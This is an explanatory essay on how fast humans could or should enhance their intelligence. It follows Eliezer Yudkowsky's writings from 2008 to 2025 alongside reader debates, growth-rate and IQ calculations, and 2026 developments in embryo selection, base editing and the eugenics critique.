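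*Complex Novelty*, from December 2008, begins with a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to enjoy woodwork and has carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because the man learns nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from the others. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, but learns less from the second cube. Learning uses up challenges, and intelligent people use them up faster, but they can also take on problems that would defeat a simpler mind. Yudkowsky doubts, for example, that anyone could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube.

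In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an earlier attempt at the subject, Yudkowsky guessed that the range of enjoyable problems grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly. By 2008 he thought the range could grow much more slowly and still be enough. Even if it grew only with the square of a mind's size, people would have more problems than they could finish before moving to the next level, so his minimum pace doesn't depend on avoiding boredom. He expected people to leave each level with nearly all of its challenges untouched, and thought this would be one of the sad things about such a life.

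Yudkowsky bases his minimum rate of growth on memory. Someone who lives for centuries keeps acquiring knowledge and skills, and has to become more intelligent to connect them. Otherwise they would be lost in "a sea of disconnected memories and associations". But people can also cope with too many memories by forgetting. One reader of a later post said he could be satisfied with ups and downs of a constant size, since his memory was too bad for him to need constant improvement. Another saw no more point in solving endless artificial mathematical problems than in carving table legs. The minimum applies only to people who want to keep what they have learned and build on it.

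*31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's summary for authors and futurists, adds a maximum rate of growth. Under its fifth law, people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. Yudkowsky gives no number for either limit and does not show that the minimum is lower than the maximum. If integrating experiences required faster upgrades than a person could absorb, no rate would satisfy both limits, and the person would have to forget more or live less eventfully.

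### Two per cent a year

Yudkowsky tried out a growth rate in *Continuous Improvement*, a post of 11 January 2009, but he used it to calculate lifespan, not to recommend a speed. Robin Hanson had noted that an investment earning 2% a year grows by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years. Yudkowsky replied that the observable universe doesn't contain that many atoms, and Hanson said he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. In the post, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if minds had a limit of roughly that kind.

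Suppose that the value of a person's life rises with the cube of their brain's size, and that they want it to rise by 2% every year. The time in which the brain must grow tenfold is then

3 × ln 10 / ln 1.02 ≈ 349 years.

Yudkowsky rounds this to 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which allows 80 tenfold increases and gives his lifespan of about 28,000 years. But this count starts from a single atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. No one could collect all those atoms in time, either. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so the person would have to use matter from within it, and its roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms would last less than 15,000 years.

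The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If value rose only in proportion to brain size, 10⁸⁰ atoms would last about 6,300 years for a mind that started with a human-sized brain. If instead each fixed addition to the brain multiplied the value of life by the same amount, as Yudkowsky's 2002 guess might suggest, the brain could grow by a constant amount each year. Yudkowsky thought minds growing linearly like this could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology.

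Yudkowsky had several reasons for considering percentage growth. People get used to improvements and tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so a fixed gain would eventually feel like nothing. Larger brains might also form larger memories, which would need still larger brains. These reasons don't show that a good life must improve by a constant percentage forever, and Yudkowsky presents the idea as a possibility.

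The figures also help us judge what "gradual" might mean. A brain growing tenfold in 349 years grows by about 0.7% a year, too little for anyone to notice from month to month. It would be 70% larger after 80 years and four times its original size after 210. Yudkowsky gives roughly the same ratio for human and chimpanzee brains, a difference that took evolution millions of years to produce. A pace that felt slow to the person would therefore take them far outside the ancestral range within a few ordinary lifetimes.

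### Changing sex as a test case

Yudkowsky published *Changing Emotions* the day after "Growing Up is Hard". It examines in detail what it would take to make one large change, turning a man into a woman in brain as well as body. A man on a mailing list had prompted the essay by talking of making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself.

Giving a man a female body, with no other changes to his mind, would still require changes to his brain's maps of touch and movement, and a martial artist might need another year of practice to regain his skill. Since his desires would stay the same, Yudkowsky describes the result as a man wearing a female body like a suit of clothing. Replacing the Y chromosome in an adult man's cells would not help much, because his brain has already developed. He might end up with a poor mixture of male and female patterns at best, or die of seizures at worst.

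If an AI rewrote a man's whole brain into a woman's at once, Yudkowsky would not call the woman who woke up the same person. If the AI made the change gradually, it might have to redesign other parts of the brain just to keep the patient stable, because he believes that evolution produced a working male brain and a working female brain but never tested the stages in between. He also thinks of a memory as a recording made for particular circuits, so without her old circuits the woman might not be able to understand her own past. His solution is a brain that keeps both sets of circuits and can switch between them, which the person would need to keep even after changing back. No human has ever had such a brain, so the AI would have to go beyond human designs to preserve the person.

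Upgrading a mind in small steps may help someone remain the same person, but it doesn't make the change safe, because each step can still lead to a brain that natural selection has never tested.

Several readers rejected the premise about identity. One argued that whether you are the same person tomorrow is not an objective fact, so anyone who wants to try being female can decide they would still be the same person. Another pointed out that adolescence, ageing and strokes already change people greatly, so nobody can avoid the problem by refusing upgrades. He suggested trying out new emotions for a fixed time, with an automatic return that the altered person could not cancel, and then deciding whether to adopt them again. The automatic return would address Yudkowsky's fear that someone who makes a bad change won't want to reverse it. But the trial would work only if the restored person could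 still understand what the experience had been like, which is the problem the double set of circuits was supposed to solve.

Transgender readers had relevant experience, although hormones change a brain far less than the rewrite Yudkowsky imagined. One reported that many small changes had made her almost a completely different person, and thought that having them all at once would probably have destroyed her sanity. Her account supports a slow pace whatever one believes about identity. Another had to relearn how to run, and for about a year her sense of her body lagged behind its shape. When it caught up, she could no longer remember how her old body had felt, but her other memories were intact. This suggests that memories may survive changes to the brain better than Yudkowsky feared, with some loss of detail. A third reader made a similar point about emotions, saying that even without a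 second brain he could remember being disgusted by things that no longer disgusted him.

Readers also disputed how much of the difference between men and women is innate. A transgender woman argued that gender identity works like other social identities, and that we should presume a behaviour is social until there is biological evidence otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that experiments had established real sex differences, and that if brains had no sex, people whose brains did not match their bodies could simply adopt the gender that matched their bodies. Another commenter objected to presuming either answer. A bisexual man who had had relationships with men and women thought the differences were real but small, and found it harder to imagine himself as a sports enthusiast than as a woman. The sexes differ on average in many measures of the brain but overlap a great deal, so a man might become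 a woman without changing as much as Yudkowsky supposed. He would not have to become a typical woman, or the woman he would have been had he been born female. These objections weaken the example more than the general argument, because someone who wanted a mind unlike any human's would still face the same difficulties with untested stages and old memories.

### Environments before minds

Yudkowsky drew the 23rd of the 31 laws from these difficulties. Before changing minds, people should ask what they could achieve by changing the world around them, and then prefer small mental changes to large ones. In 2002 he had been bolder and proposed attaching human drives to new kinds of problems, with little concern for staying faithful to "the human mode of existence".

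In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky made one exception for the happiness set point, the level to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Some twin studies suggested that up to 80% of the variation in happiness was genetic, though a reader who looked it up found a figure of 50%. Yudkowsky wrote that he would delete the set point "without a qualm" if no improvement in circumstances could make people much happier for long.

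Twin studies can't establish that condition. They measure how much genes contribute to differences between people living in existing environments, and a much better environment could still make everyone happier. Height is strongly inherited too, yet average heights rose in many countries as diets improved. The exception also seems inconsistent with Yudkowsky's other views. In the same post he hesitated to stop people from getting used to good things, because that seemed close to removing boredom, and six days earlier he had called emotions among the most dangerous things to alter. One reader objected that his low level of happiness was part of who he was and drove him to create things.

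### Growing by one's own effort

Changing the environment first would also leave people more to do for themselves. *Free to Optimize* imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you the missing $250. You seem to have earned almost all the money, but if the AI would have made up any shortfall, you could have done nothing and still had $1,000,000. If it had instead given you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earned, it would have helped you far more, yet every dollar you earned would have added to your total.

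Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a Friendly AI could give people a world with better rules and then leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, as engineers use the law of gravity. He also wants people to become stronger over time and to rely on their own brains and bodies, or on tools they know how to build. An AI that raised everyone's intelligence to a chosen level would take this away in the same way as the gift of $250. Slow growth would give people time between upgrades to learn what their new abilities can do and to decide what they want next. Yudkowsky writes that dangerous options should have "correspondingly difficult locks", so that anyone able to open one already understands the danger.

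This is hard to combine with AI-guided enhancement. A person whose upgrade needs 25 supporting adjustments could not follow them all, at least at first, and would be relying on help they can't understand. One reader of *Free to Optimize* similarly worried that rules good enough to improve human life might be so complicated that living under them would be like living under an alien mind. The AI could perhaps handle the adjustments while holding everyone to the same known conditions, such as mastering one upgrade before receiving another. People would then earn their own growth, but the AI would still decide what counted as mastery.

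## Enhancing people without superintelligent help

People with no trustworthy AI to guide them could still alter their own brains and learn from their mistakes. "Growing Up is Hard" discusses this route in one paragraph, which is mostly about failure. Someone who made a bad change might die or be stored on disk while an earlier backup took their place. People taking this route would hope to become smart enough to alter themselves more skillfully before their brains had accumulated so many changes that each new one broke them.

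### Backups and their limits

Yudkowsky was presumably imagining minds that already ran on computers, since nobody can back up a living brain. Mistakes would then be much easier to undo than in surgery, because a person could try out a change on a copy and discard the copy if it went mad. But he warned that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear. Suppose a flaw appears at a random time, after five years on average. A ten-year trial would catch it 86% of the time, but someone in a hurry who stopped after one year would catch it only 18% of the time.

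Backups give even less protection against goal drift, since a person whose standards have shifted may see no reason to go back. The unaltered original could decide whether to go back instead, but it could no longer follow the reasons of a mind that had been upgraded many times.

Yudkowsky thought upgrading humans could lead to something worse than death. He expected a malfunctioning AI to kill everyone and fill the galaxy with something worthless, such as smiley faces, but upgraded humans might become insane gods who ruled over people in hell forever. He said this was only what his understanding at the time predicted. He also granted that people upgrading themselves without an AI's help had some chance of succeeding by trial and error, whereas an AI's builders would need extremely precise knowledge. Even so, he was annoyed by people who asked why we shouldn't augment humans instead of building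 AI, as if augmentation would not be "a desperate race against madness".

### "Back off and augment"

By 2023 Yudkowsky was recommending human enhancement himself. The day after *Time* published his call for a halt to further AI training runs, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a few years' delay would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. Yudkowsky said no, and that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement instead, though he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to help. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and gave several versions of it. People might train in brain scanners to notice when they were rationalising. Researchers might also slice and scan a brain, run it on a computer and upgrade the copy, which he called quite dangerous but without "the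 utter lethality of artificial intelligence".

Upgrading a scanned brain is very close to the unassisted route that "Growing Up is Hard" described in 2009, and Yudkowsky still thought it dangerous. His argument from that essay also came up when Patel suggested breeding people to be both smarter and friendlier. Yudkowsky answered that selection never changes only one trait, and that people nicer than anyone before them would be outside the conditions to which human psychology is adapted, so "weird stuff will happen to those people".

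In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky shortened his advice to "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. One reader called this a worse version of OpenAI's plan to use AI to align AI. Another replied that augmentation starts with humans who already have acceptable goals and makes them more intelligent, while OpenAI's plan starts with intelligent machines and tries to give them acceptable goals. A third thought anyone who feared superhuman machines should also be uneasy about people with an IQ of 300 who still had ordinary drives for status. The best answer to this objection was that humans care about one another at least somewhat, and would probably continue to unless someone radically rearranged their brains.

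Yudkowsky and Soares set out the plan more fully in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. People "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting unworkable ideas to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares want such researchers to start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. The researchers would also need years or decades, with AI development halted throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as the most promising of several options, but are very uncertain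 whether it would work.

### How far the two positions conflict

The later plan involves a much smaller change than the hundredfold increase in intelligence or the enlarged frontal cortex discussed in the 2009 essay. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, had already argued that Einstein and a "village idiot" have nearly the same brain design, differing perhaps by minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's design is very different from both. On that view, a person could become much more intelligent without much redesign.

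But a step beyond Einstein goes beyond nearly everyone who has ever lived, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how large a step they mean. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If it followed a bell curve all the way up, about eight people alive today would exceed 190, and probably none of the roughly 100 billion people in history would have exceeded 205. Tests can't measure that high, so this is only a rough guide to where the human range ends. A few brilliant people with healthy minds are also weaker evidence of safety than thousands of generations of natural selection.

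Yudkowsky and Soares address the older worry by proposing that researchers be enhanced only enough to design a safe AI. The researchers would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into superintelligences millions of times larger. The AI they design could presumably guide any larger upgrades, so modest enhancement would come before AI-guided enhancement instead of replacing it.

The method could also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" but do not choose a technique. Geneticists could stay closer to the ancestral range by using variants that healthy people already carry, as one reader of the 2009 essay proposed. All the changes would be present from conception, so the brain could adjust as it grew, as the brains of the *ARHGAP11B* mice did. No adult would go through six upgrades in a row.

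Halting AI development would only partly remove the pressure to enhance people quickly. One LessWrong reader could barely see how advanced AI could be banned, and saw no way to make a ban thorough enough to stop reckless groups from building it within ten or twenty years. Another argued that a long pause has its own dangers, because a dictatorship with modern technology might never fall. Anyone who took these warnings seriously would want to enhance people quickly, even though the plan is to do it slowly.

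The largest change is in Yudkowsky's view of the alternative. In 2009 he was comparing human upgrading with a cleanly designed AI whose makers understood it. By 2023 he was comparing it with AI systems that nobody understands, and he saw no realistic chance that a very intelligent one would turn out well. A plan with a 10% chance of success looks reckless when the alternative has a 50% chance, but sensible if that chance falls to 0.1%, so he could change his recommendation without thinking enhancement had become any safer.

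Yudkowsky and Soares say that modestly enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem, because their brains and emotions would be essentially like ours. Yet they hope these people will reach a point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they *do* succeed". No human has ever been that free of overconfidence, and the trait may be as far outside the ancestral range as the inhuman niceness Yudkowsky warned Patel about. If wishful thinking also helps to keep people sane or sociable, removing it could have effects that nobody would predict from IQ.

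### How far genes could take intelligence

In another LessWrong discussion, the founder of a gene-editing company made the boldest claim for the genetic route. He wrote that existing human variants, about 20,000 of them, would be enough to create someone with a predicted IQ of 1700. A simple model shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose n variants have equal effects that simply add up, and each is as common as its alternative. A genome with the better version everywhere then lies above the average by

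√(2n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation that these variants produce in the population. For 20,000 variants this is 200σ. If σ is 8 IQ points, the gain is 1,600 points. The result is so large because ordinary people already carry about half of the better versions, and the chance of anyone inheriting nearly all of them is practically zero.

The model doesn't show whether the effects would keep adding up in a body that had to be born and stay alive. The founder pointed out that chickens are now 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, and put the equivalent human IQ at 600, although on the usual scale it would be 700. A sceptical reader asked why intelligence should behave like chicken weight and not like running speed, which has hard mechanical limits.

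The founder conceded that it wasn't clear anyone could have an IQ of 1700. He suspected that even 300 would require changes to other aspects of human nature, possibly including wider birth canals, stronger necks and greater mental stability. He also expected that pushing ever further in one direction might overshoot an optimum, so researchers would have to measure intelligence again in each generation and choose new edits. These concessions from a supporter of enhancement are close to Yudkowsky's 2009 argument. In the nearer term, he estimated that editing based on existing data could produce someone with an IQ in the high 100s to low 200s, which is around the edge of the human range by the calculation above.

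Another reader, who had experienced psychosis, said their strong analytical abilities had made their delusions more elaborate and far more frightening, and feared that more intelligent people could suffer worse. The founder replied that most mental illness becomes less common as IQ rises and that editing could lower the risk further. That is reasonable within the normal range, where the genetic correlations are mostly favourable, but it leaves open how severe an illness would be in the few who still developed one.

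### What is possible in 2026

Choosing between embryos is the only one of these methods currently on sale. Clinics produce several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company scores each one by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Parents choosing among five embryos could expect an average gain of 2.5 IQ points, according to a calculation in a 2019 *Cell* article cited by Mother Jones (2026).

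Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a stronger model that the American company Nucleus presented in September 2026. It explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability that the company assessed in siblings. Nucleus predicts a difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, but parents should compare the top embryo with an average one, which gives a gain of about 7.2. Standard theory gives nearly the same answer:

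1.54 × √0.19 × 15 ÷ √2 ≈ 7.1 points.

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The square root of 0.19 is the correlation between score and ability, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings varying less genetically than unrelated people. With five embryos the gain is 5.4 points, about twice the 2019 estimate.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. With the same score, the best of 1,000 would be only about 15 points above average. Mother Jones reports that Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, imagines clinics making thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin cells. Even that would not bring ordinary parents' children anywhere near Einstein's intelligence.

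These gains are predictions, and nobody has followed selected children to adulthood to check them. Radar Digital reports that an American advertising watchdog concluded Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Porneso notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that most scores are based on data from people of European ancestry and predict less well for others. He also quotes the American Society for Reproductive Medicine as saying in December 2025 that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

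Editing an embryo could in principle go further, because it can add variants that neither parent has. Earlier experiments with CRISPR, which cuts both strands of DNA, often destroyed large parts of chromosomes. Base editing instead nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, used it on a cholesterol gene and the genes for fetal haemoglobin, and found no large deletions and no damage to the target chromosomes. When they injected the editor as a protein into fertilised eggs, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages of growth in the laboratory, compared with none of 19 when they injected it as RNA.

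The edits often missed some cells. In seven of nine embryos checked cell by cell, the cells did not all carry the same version of the cholesterol gene. Among 77 cells from embryos that had received the protein, 61% had the intended change in both copies. If each of five edits succeeded independently at that rate, only about 8% of cells would have all five. The New York Times (2026) quotes Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who led the team, as thinking that researchers could probably combine three or four genes, "maybe even five". In the simple model above, each variant adds 0.08 IQ points per copy, so five edits would add at most 0.8 points. The largest real variants add more than that, but five would still make little difference.

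Stronger methods would edit or select cells over many rounds and then turn a successful cell into an embryo. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) surveys these methods. Its author, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT), worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for seven years before founding the Berkeley Genomics Project. He thinks the main obstacle is correcting the cell's epigenome, the chemical settings that control which genes are active. Even with an ideal genome, a cell with the wrong settings would not produce a healthy baby. He considers several routes feasible within two decades, and a child born at the end of that period would need perhaps two more decades to become a researcher.

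Law and money are also obstacles. According to Mother Jones, Australia, the European Union, Britain, the United States and China all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. Bootstrap Bio, a startup that openly hoped to raise intelligence this way, closed for lack of funds. Other companies say they want only to prevent disease. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiles one of them, Origin Genomics in New York. Scientists disagree about whether such limits will hold. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, calls Egli's work a gateway to enhancement. Egli answers that the toxicity he found would not be justified without a medical need.

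### The charge of eugenics

Critics of these plans often call them eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who is born. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of eugenics, saying they want to replace humanity with posthumans while claiming to save it from extinction. It quotes Yudkowsky questioning whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once "transhuman children" were an option, and comparing that choice to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He also said he saw the case for letting existing people refuse upgrades.

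The quotations are good evidence of what Yudkowsky hopes for in the distant future, and they would worry anyone who thinks an unenhanced life is worth as much as an enhanced one. They are weaker evidence about the 2025 plan, which does not require anyone to enhance their children. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people who reject enhancement can still join them in stopping AI, and that the argument over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement can wait.

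Defenders of genetic enhancement usually reply that governments committed the crimes people associate with eugenics, whereas parents would make these choices. TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, describes the technology as a way to "empower parents". But one supporter, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, argues that parents choosing among embryos are obliged to pick the one they expect to have the best life, as Veit (2026) recalls in *Should Parents Genetically Engineer Their Children?*. If many people came to believe that, parents who declined to do so could be blamed even if the law left them free to choose.

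Parental choice also gives no say to the child, who bears the risk. In 2009 Yudkowsky was describing people who risked their own minds and might have a backup. An engineered child would not have consented, would have no earlier self to restore, and might grow up knowing that other people were counting on them to solve alignment.
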